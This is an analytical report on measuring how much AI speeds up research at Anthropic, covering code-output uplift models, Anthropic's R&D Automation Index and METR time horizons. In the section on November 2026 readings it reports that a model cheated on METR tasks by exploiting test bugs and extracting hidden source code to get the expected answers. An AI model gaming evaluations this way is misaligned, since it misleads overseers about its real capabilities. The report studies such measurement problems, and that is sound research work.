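The 80% is a share of today's code, much of which would not exist without AI, so it can't be used directly as the automated task fraction in a takeoff model. If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times everything they used to merge. These two figures alone are compatible with AI having added new code without replacing any of the coding engineers did before. But some of the other 20% is automatically generated, so engineers surely write less by hand than they did.

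The 80% also leaves out all the research work that produces no code, as well as the work engineers still do in telling Claude what to write and checking the result.

Data from outside Anthropic confirm that AI can write a large share of code without a comparably large increase in output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits by 170,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US, but that this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. At the software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, a share at least as high as Anthropic's, but pull requests per developer had only doubled.

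### Kwa's calculation

The increase in output is more informative than the share. In July 2026, Kwa used it to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic, treating research as a combination of code and other work, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. He also says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

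In the simplest version, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. If *s* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and *M* is the factor by which code output has risen, then researcher uplift *U* is

$$U=M^{s}=8^{0.5}\approx 2.83.$$

The calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would be 3.22.

The share of one half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the same eightfold rise would imply an uplift of 1.87, and at 70% it would imply 4.29. A share of exactly one third would imply an uplift of 2. Anthropic could presumably work out the share from old calendars and commit records, but it has not published a figure.

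### Why the elasticity hardly matters at eightfold

An elasticity of exactly 1 is a convenient assumption with little evidence behind it, so Kwa also works out the general case. Let *g* be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and ε the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Researchers are assumed to divide their time in the way that gets the most research done, both before and after AI. Then

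$$U=\left(1-s+s\,g^{\varepsilon-1}\right)^{1/(\varepsilon-1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M=\frac{g^{\varepsilon}}{U^{\varepsilon-1}}.$$

The first equation is the formula for time savings that Cunningham gives. The second follows from the fact that code output is the speed of coding times the hours spent on it, and those hours change when coding gets cheaper. Since *M* is known to be 8, one can choose an elasticity, solve for the speedup *g* and then calculate the uplift:

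| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The inferred uplift barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, because two effects offset each other. If the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers will have moved time out of coding. They can then have produced eight times as much code only if AI sped up coding enormously, which freed a lot of time for other work. If the elasticity is high, code substitutes easily for other work, so researchers will have moved nearly all their time into coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

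That the two effects cancel almost exactly is a coincidence. For elasticities near 1, the change in uplift is approximately

$$\Delta\ln U\approx s(1-s)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}-\ln M\right](\varepsilon-1).$$

The bracket is zero when *M* equals *e*², or about 7.39. Anthropic's figure is close to that, so the estimate stays within 3% of 2.83 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. If code output had risen 20-fold, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts of about 3.4 and 6.0. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's output keeps growing, and Kwa thinks the increase may already have passed tenfold by the end of the second quarter.

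Even so, he prefers code output to direct measurements of how much faster people code. Suppose we knew from a trial that AI made coding eight times as fast, but not how much code people then wrote. If they spent half their time coding before AI, uplift would be 1.78 at an elasticity of zero, 2.83 at 1 and 4.5 at 2. Code output narrows this range because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time.

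The eightfold rise in code output is also evidence about the elasticity of substitution. If it were zero, researchers who once spent half their time coding could at most double their code output, however much AI sped up their coding. Kwa considers it reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times as fast and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it. Given the eightfold rise, these assumptions imply an elasticity of at least 0.5, which would count against the assumption of no substitution in METR's simple takeoff model. But the argument requires that a line of code today be worth as much as a line from 2024. If only a quarter of the new output is equivalent to code from 2024, the true rise is twofold and even an elasticity of zero is possible.

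### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code for a large training run, where mistakes do more damage. Kwa therefore separates low-stakes from high-stakes code in his second model and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If low-stakes coding becomes 27 times as fast, high-stakes coding becomes only three times as fast. He sets the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds at 0.5, since plotting scripts can't replace a working training system, and keeps coding's total share of time at half.

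| Share of old coding time on low-stakes code | Speedup, low-stakes | Speedup, high-stakes | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

Uplift is below 2.83 in every row because a disproportionate share of the new lines is low-stakes code. In the 50% row, researchers write nearly 12 times as much low-stakes code but only about four times as much high-stakes code. They write eight times as many lines in total, but the code is worth only about 6.2 times as much.

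Kwa rejects low-stakes shares below 30% or above 90%. A share below 30% would require AI to speed up low-stakes coding by more than 45 times, and a share above 90% would mean that researchers at a leading AI company had spent almost no coding time on anything important. However, the cube root is his own assumption, and he doesn't vary it. The results are also more sensitive to the elasticity than before, changing by up to 17% in either direction when the low-stakes share is 30%.

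### Verbose, barely useful and enjoyable code

Neither of these models discounts lines that add nothing. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, though it also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. In the simple model, uplift falls below 2 if the real increase in code is less than fourfold, so the question is whether at least half of the increase could be illusory.

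AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's first randomized trial, the ten developers who completed tasks in both conditions wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a "sketchy" central estimate. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

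Kwa doubts that verbosity exaggerates the total by much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline. Output later rose to eight times the baseline with models that don't seem much wordier, so verbosity should explain little of that rise. This is a good argument as long as people still read the code. He concedes that researchers who move too fast to read it may let it bloat further.

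*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives some independent support for his reading of the timing. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, Claude Code's effect on commits fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. A better model can evidently raise output on its own, and commits are harder to inflate than lines of code.

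A second problem is that some code works but has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The models already account for some of this because they treat each extra unit of code as worth less than the one before.

Kwa also suggests a lower bound on the value of such code. Most people at METR get a speedup of less than 25x on it, so an hour with AI produces less than 25 hours' worth of hand-written code. If that output were worth less than an hour of core coding by hand, they would have done better to write core code. Assuming people choose sensibly, each unit of such code is therefore worth at least 4% of a unit of core code, which is a very low bound.

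They may not, because coding with AI can be more fun than the alternatives. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and researchers increased their coding time from 50% to 70% of the week because they enjoy it. They would still produce eight times as much code, but 40% less of everything else, and uplift would be 2.19 instead of 2.83. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets better, whereas verbosity should be closer to a constant factor.

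He is less concerned about the number of contributors. If salespeople have started to write code, they probably pull the average down, which would hide some of the gain among engineers. The average could be too high if occasional contributors have dropped out, but he sees no sign of that. An uneven distribution also has a modest effect. If half the staff write twice as much code as before and the other half write 14 times as much, the mean is still eight times as much, but the average uplift is 2.58.

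Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks coding agents are unlikely to have raised uplift at Anthropic by less than a factor of 2. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single metric. Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it has very little value. That leaves roughly 2.5 times as much real code, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.58 in the simple model. He also worries more than Kwa about which people the average covers.

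They disagree about two discounts that nobody outside Anthropic can measure. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by having engineers rate a random sample of merged changes from both 2024 and 2026 on what each change accomplishes and whether anyone needed it.

### What happens to extra code downstream

Other developers' records show how much of an increase in code reaches later stages of production. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* provides the most detailed records, from a mid-sized business software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The firm measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025.

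Part of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. This gave a 1.46-fold increase at the April 2026 level of use. Only about 12% came at once, and the rest built up as people used the tools more. The evidence that AI raised output is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give an average effect of 14% to 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level.

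Engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a public target also gives them a reason to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features more than doubled. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show how valuable the added code was.

The strain appeared in code review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a rise in sudden failures but not in slower ones, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Anthropic has also found that human review is now a bottleneck, and that its staff generate far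 more ideas than the company can pursue.

Lines of code per developer at this company rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level. That is close to Anthropic's 2.5 times in late 2025, when its staff probably had the same generation of models that the company was using by April 2026. The similarity makes the earlier part of Anthropic's increase more credible, but there is no comparison from an outside company for the later jump to eightfold.

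Demirer and colleagues track code through to published software. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and measured the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. They distinguish between autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | Combined level (1 = no AI) |
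|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 |

Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level, commits to 2.8 times and releases to only 1.3 times. Kwa's simple formula would give an uplift of 4.2 based on lines of code, which is hard to believe given the small rise in releases. Similarly, the number of new apps in four online stores grew, but their total use in the first three months did not.

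The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. The combined level adds up effects from different groups of developers, and the figure for releases leaves out unattended agents. A release can also contain more features than it used to. The study averages percentage changes across people, so those who had coded little before count as much as full-time professionals. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by 62% in the most active quarter, who are the better comparison for Anthropic's staff. Much of the code AI researchers write is also for experiments and never needs a release.

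Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage requires. This is compatible with Kwa's minimum of 0.5 because Kwa considers how a researcher trades off code against other work and lets the researcher move time to wherever it is most useful, while Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed. If code and later effort initially matter equally, an eightfold rise in code produces a gain of only 26% at the next stage under their formula.

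Kwa's calculation is therefore about right if researchers put the time that AI saves them on coding into the work that limits their progress, such as interpreting results. The gain could be much smaller if they use that time to write more code, or if the delay comes from waiting for someone else's review.

### From researcher uplift to the overall pace

Kwa measures uplift as if everyone worked that many times faster, not as if there were that many times as many people. To get from there to the pace of AI research, he borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

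$$\text{pace of research}=(\text{labour speedup})^{0.55}\times(\text{compute})^{0.45}.$$

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is thus consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress. The table also applies the lower exponents that METR assumes in its simple takeoff model:

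| Estimate of researcher uplift | Uplift | Pace at exponent 0.55 | Pace at 0.35 | Pace at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush's discounts for verbosity and low value | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Simple model, all code equal | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| Uplift needed to double the pace at 0.55 | 3.52 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.13 |

The exponent, which nobody has measured, makes more difference than the disagreement between Kwa and Rush. With an exponent of 0.55, the formula gives 2.14 for a fourfold acceleration of labour, compared with the 1.75 that Redwood Research estimated for AI progress as a whole, which also depends on larger training runs. That exponent suits people who work faster. If much of Anthropic's extra code comes from engineers running several agents in parallel, more experiments are ready at once but none finishes sooner,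 so a lower exponent would be more appropriate.

On the simple model, an uplift of 3.5 from coding alone would require about 12 times as much code per person as before AI. Kwa thinks that uplift could arrive within a year or so, and that AI would have to be doing more than 90% of the coding by then. The pace in these calculations excludes growth in compute, which he says is tripling every year. At an exponent of 0.45, that growth alone multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year.

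## Anthropic's index of how much research work AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduces an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research work by how large a part Claude plays in it. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. These figures address how much of the research AI has taken over from people more directly than records of code output, which show only that Anthropic's engineers produce more than they used to.

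The index is the most direct public attempt so far to measure an automated task fraction inside an AI company. But the 26% figure depends on where one draws the line between AI helping with the work and AI doing it. If the line is drawn elsewhere, the same ratings can give a fraction of zero or of more than 90%.

### The automation scale

Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for tracking the automation of AI research task by task. Epoch wanted something closer to the research itself than the usual proxies, such as training compute and benchmark scores. The scale has six levels, which Anthropic calls automation levels:

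| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing useful |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups or polishing text, without changing who does the work or how |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
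| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The levels describe who directs the work and how much of it AI carries out, not how much time AI saves. If an engineer spends a day correcting an agent on a task that would have taken a day by hand, the task can still count as AL4. This could happen in practice, since developers in METR's first randomized trial used AI on most of the tasks where they were allowed to, and took longer on them.

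The top level also has more than one definition. Epoch's wording allows a little human involvement, so an agent that restarts a crashed training run overnight might qualify. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's version as requiring the AI to identify a problem, determine what work is needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. That test is much stricter because people still choose most research problems.

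### How Anthropic produced the ratings

Anthropic calls the index a prototype. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages and other documentation. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the post, says that Anthropic's researchers developed the technical proof of concept and that outside experts took part in a workshop to look for flaws in the proposed measurements.

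Unlike surveys, work records don't require anyone to imagine a month without AI. They can also include work that people did without an agent, such as a design discussion on Slack, which a study of agent transcripts would miss.

The result still depends on how finely the raters divide the work. Suppose Claude leads nine of a project's ten steps, and a person decides on the experimental design. If the project counts as one task, it probably belongs at AL3 because a person made the main decision, and the share of tasks that AI leads is zero. If each step counts as a task, the share is 90%. For its own list, Epoch's rule was to split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires forecasting what AI will learn to do first.

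How tasks are weighted matters as much as where their boundaries are drawn. If Claude mostly leads short tasks, leading 26% of tasks by count would mean leading a smaller share of the hours. Weighting by compute could give a different share, which Anthropic's other figures roughly bound. In one week in July, 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, while the safety share within AI-driven research was about 12%. If AI-driven work is part of the total, it can have used at most about half of the research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded the company's total for safety.

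The bound is loose, and Anthropic calls both percentages conservative estimates. They still suggest that AI-driven work leans more towards safety than the rest of the company's research, and so is not a random sample of it.

### One set of ratings, three fractions

The August ratings give these shares, depending on the lowest level that counts as automated:

| What counts as automated | Share of measured work |
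|---|---|
| AL5 only | 0% |
| AL4 or above | 26% |
| AL3 or above | More than 90% |

The figure of about 90% includes the 26% of work that Claude leads. This is easy to miss in press reports such as Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, which says Claude leads 26% of the work and "also" collaborates on about 90%. Excluding the 26% leaves between 64% and 74% of the work at exactly AL3, where Claude does large pieces under close direction.

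Takeoff models don't all need the same cut-off. AL4 is too low for the automated coder in AI Futures Project's model, which could replace a project's entire coding staff, because at AL4 a person still supervises and approves every task. METR's simple model assumes that people work only on tasks that AI cannot do, so its fraction also corresponds most closely to AL5. Yet METR put that fraction between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, when hardly any of Anthropic's work was even at AL4. These figures are consistent only if METR's fraction includes partial help, as an estimate based on the time AI saves would.

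One way to include partial help is to give each level credit for the share of human labour it replaces. As an illustration, suppose 65% of the work is at AL3, AI replaces 80% of the labour on AL4 tasks, and lower levels save nothing. The automated fraction then depends on *b*, the share of labour that AI replaces at AL3:

$$f=0.26\times 0.8+0.65\,b.$$

If AL3 collaboration saves no labour, *f* is 0.21. If it saves a fifth, *f* is 0.34, and if it saves half, *f* is 0.53. Most of the uncertainty in *f* therefore comes from AL3 work, a large block that Anthropic's headline figure leaves out. A takeoff model using the index would need an estimate of how much time people save on AL3 work, which the scale was not meant to measure.

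### The rise from February to August

A measure that counts only work above a fixed threshold can rise sharply, as the AL4 share did from under 1% to 26% in six months, even if the underlying change is steady. If Claude gradually takes on a larger part of every task, the AL4 share stays near zero while tasks move up from AL2 to AL3, then jumps when many of them cross into AL4 at about the same time.

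A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each task has a score for how large a part AI plays in it, the scores follow a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up at a constant speed. The AL4 share is the part of the curve above a fixed line. Setting that share to 1% in February and 26% in August gives the following series:

| Month | Share at AL4 or above in the example |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Under 0.01% |
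| November 2025 | 0.1% |
| February 2026 | 1% |
| May 2026 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 26% |
| November 2026 | 58% |
| February 2027 | 85% |

In this example, AI's part in the work grows no faster in 2026 than in 2025, even though the AL4 share barely rises in 2025 and rises sharply in 2026. The last two rows are not a forecast, because the hardest tasks may be much further from the line than a bell curve implies. Other curves through the same two readings give very different dates for reaching 100%. A straight line reaches it about a year and a half after August, while a constant growth rate reaches it within three months.

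The growth rate is nearly meaningless because the February share is given only as "under 1%". The share grew 29-fold if it started at 0.9% and 260-fold if it started at 0.1%. The increase in percentage points is about the same either way, so it is the safer number to quote.

The mix of work can also differ between months, so a month with many routine evaluations could have a higher AL4 share than one in which staff planned a new training run, even with the same model. A better model can also raise many tasks to AL4 at once. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March, so part of the rise may be a jump that came with that model.

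Company policy affects the index too. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down frontier development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. A rule requiring human approval for more decisions could move work from AL4 to AL3 without any change in Claude's capabilities. Takeoff models usually derive the automated fraction from AI's capabilities, and a fall in the index caused by such a rule would provide no information about them.

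### Claude as the judge

Having Claude rate Claude's contribution is a weakness. The AL4 share is especially sensitive to a lenient judge, because so much of the work is at AL3, one level below. If 65% of the work is truly at AL3 and the judge rates a tenth of that work as AL4, the error adds 6.5 percentage points to the AL4 share, a quarter of the reported 26%.

There are reasons to suspect that errors run in this direction. The language model that judged METR's transcripts tended to make the agent look more useful than staff thought it was. The records may also overstate Claude's contribution. For example, early staff claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions turned out to be too generous. A judge that reads an enthusiastic Slack message from the day of the result cannot account for what a later investigation would find.

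A constant bias in the judge would affect the trend less than the level, but the bias may not be constant if the judge changed along with the models it was rating. A fair comparison between February and August requires the same judge and instructions for both months.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method across companies. Park says outside verification of the index would require a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. There would be no particular reason to expect another company's model to favour Claude, but the same messages in the same records could mislead it. Having people who know the projects rate a random sample would be a stronger check. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside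 organisations, whose work would include monitoring metrics like this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### Missing records and a changing mix of work

An index based on documents omits work that nobody wrote down. Much of that is probably human work, such as reading, thinking and informal conversation, and omitting it overstates AI's share. But the index can also miss AI's work. When an agent fixes a problem that engineers would once have discussed on Slack, that discussion may not happen. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were active simultaneously on the company's busiest internal platform in August, and staff almost certainly didn't write about everything those agents did. It isn't clear which omission is larger.

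The mix of work also changes as AI makes some tasks take less effort. Suppose a team did 100 tasks in February and led all of them. In August, it still leads the same 100 tasks, but agents also complete 35 analyses that nobody would have done before. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, even though it hasn't taken over any of the team's earlier work.

This is an extreme case, and some of Anthropic's increase surely comes from work that people once led, though it is hard to say how much. Extra work of this kind already made up 27% of what staff did with Claude in the company's 2025 survey. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

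The index can still show whether people are handing AI the lead on the work they now do, but it doesn't measure the share of their pre-AI work that AI now leads.

### Epoch's list of research tasks

Economists deal with a similar problem in price indices by pricing a fixed basket of goods. The equivalent for AI research would be a fixed list of tasks, weighted by how much time each took before AI. In the example of the 35 extra analyses, such a list would correctly show that AI had taken over none of the original work.

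Epoch has drawn up a first version of the list, based on a literature review and brainstorming. It contains more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle at a frontier AI company. One category, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and serving finished models. Epoch divides it into three parts:

- **Monitoring runs:** watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they arise and getting the run back on track.
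- **Hardware operations:** keeping large clusters of chips healthy, busy and quick to recover from faults.
- **Inference reliability:** keeping the systems that serve models to users stable and fast.

Each part contains several specific tasks, and Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far it thought current AI automates it. By contrast, the first task O*NET lists for the closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

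Epoch considered organising the list by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared under several stages, and others fitted none. It also divided tasks that require research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, more finely than the rest, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. These choices affect any simple count. If all the tasks had equal weight, each would make up less than 2% of research, and splitting one judgement task into five would make full automation look further away.

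A shared task list could be used to track the automated fraction and to improve other kinds of evidence. Companies could ask staff how much AI speeds up each task and sort usage logs into the same categories. When a benchmark score rises, researchers could use the list to see which parts of the job the benchmark covers.

Epoch describes its ratings as quite subjective and asks AI researchers to correct the list. A fixed list also goes out of date. Human researchers write memos to share their findings, but AI systems might share results another way, so that task could disappear without AI learning to do it well. New tasks may take its place, and future AI systems could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. A company could partly address this by keeping the old list for comparisons with the past and rating its current work separately. If AI's share rose much faster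 on the current work than on the old list, that would suggest new tasks that take few resources accounted for much of the increase.

### Outside evidence and other companies

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's ratings comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. METR found that people remained in control of the research and that much of the speedup came from using AI as a research assistant. However, it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would "play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These findings fit an index with most work at AL3 and none at AL5.

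It is also a reason to doubt that the figure would still be 26% if tasks were weighted by importance. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If Claude mostly leads less important work, that work's share of the total value is below 26%.

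METR's assessment also shows how hard it may be for the public to check such figures. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Embedded evaluators could face the same restriction, and might be able to confirm the index but not publish the examples behind it. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would release its own analysis of its speed of progress in the coming weeks.

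The most comparable figures from another company are OpenAI's success rates for its coding agents, which completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. That rate is higher than Anthropic's 26% even though OpenAI's standard is stricter, since AL4 allows a person to correct the AI along the way. But OpenAI counts only tasks that someone gave to an agent, while Anthropic's index aims to cover all recorded research work. Comparing the two companies would require rating both on the same list of tasks, including those that nobody gives to an agent.

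## Capability tests on research and engineering tasks

Capability tests give every model the same tasks, including tasks that nobody would normally hand to an agent. This avoids the changing mix of work that complicates Anthropic's index and OpenAI's success rates. However, the tests measure only what AI can do on their own tasks, while a takeoff model requires an estimate of how much of a laboratory's work AI can take over. The best-known result, METR's time horizon, is harder to convert into a task fraction than it looks, even though it is expressed in hours of human work.

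### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

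METR uses more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and human reviewers check any that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

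$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}.$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80%.

A model with a 50% chance on the curve can have a much higher or lower chance on individual tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for automation because a team that knows which tasks AI reliably completes can hand those over with little checking. If AI had a 50% chance of success on every task, the team would have to check them all.

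The curve also assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate each time their length doubles. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, so most of the growth between those two models was in the 2-to-30-minute range.

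The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post, allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that the doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were all faster or slower than they should be by as much as one person typically differs from another. Such an error would not change the doubling time, but it would affect an estimate of the current automated fraction, which depends on the length of the horizon.

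### Readings up to November 2026

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and finding a model's limit requires tasks that the model fails. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

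OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added a different problem. When METR tested it in June 2026, it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three estimates, depending on how it scores such attempts:

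| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

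Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for estimating a task fraction, since a researcher who asks for working code and gets an exploit still needs the code. But the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had tried. METR notes that the wording of instructions can change how often models cheat, so the 11-hour figure may understate what the model could do with better instructions or training.

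METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week suggests a horizon of around 40 hours, well beyond what the older tasks could measure.

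### From a horizon to a task fraction

Forecasters disagree about whether takeoff models should use time horizons. Estimating an automated task fraction from time horizons also requires knowing how research hours divide between short and long tasks, how reliable AI has to be before people give it a task, and how much work it takes to check the results.

The following illustration uses a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which roughly match METR's measurements for Mythos Preview. The source for METR's 80% figure is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam. With these values, *b* is 1 and the chance of success is 16/(16 + *t*). The division of research hours is an assumption chosen only to show how the calculation works.

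| Task length | Assumed share of research hours before AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 20% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 67% |
| 40 hours | 25% | 29% |
| 160 hours | 20% | 9% |

Suppose a team gives AI every task up to the chosen horizon and does the longer ones by hand. Writing instructions and checking the result take a fixed share *c* of the time the task would take by hand. If AI fails, someone does the whole task by hand. On average, the team saves a share *p* − *c* of the by-hand time on each task it delegates.

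| Share of research hours | Tasks with at least 50% success | Tasks with at least 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| In tasks given to AI | 55% | 30% |
| In tasks AI completes | 44% | 27% |
| Saved, if *c* is a quarter | 30% | 20% |
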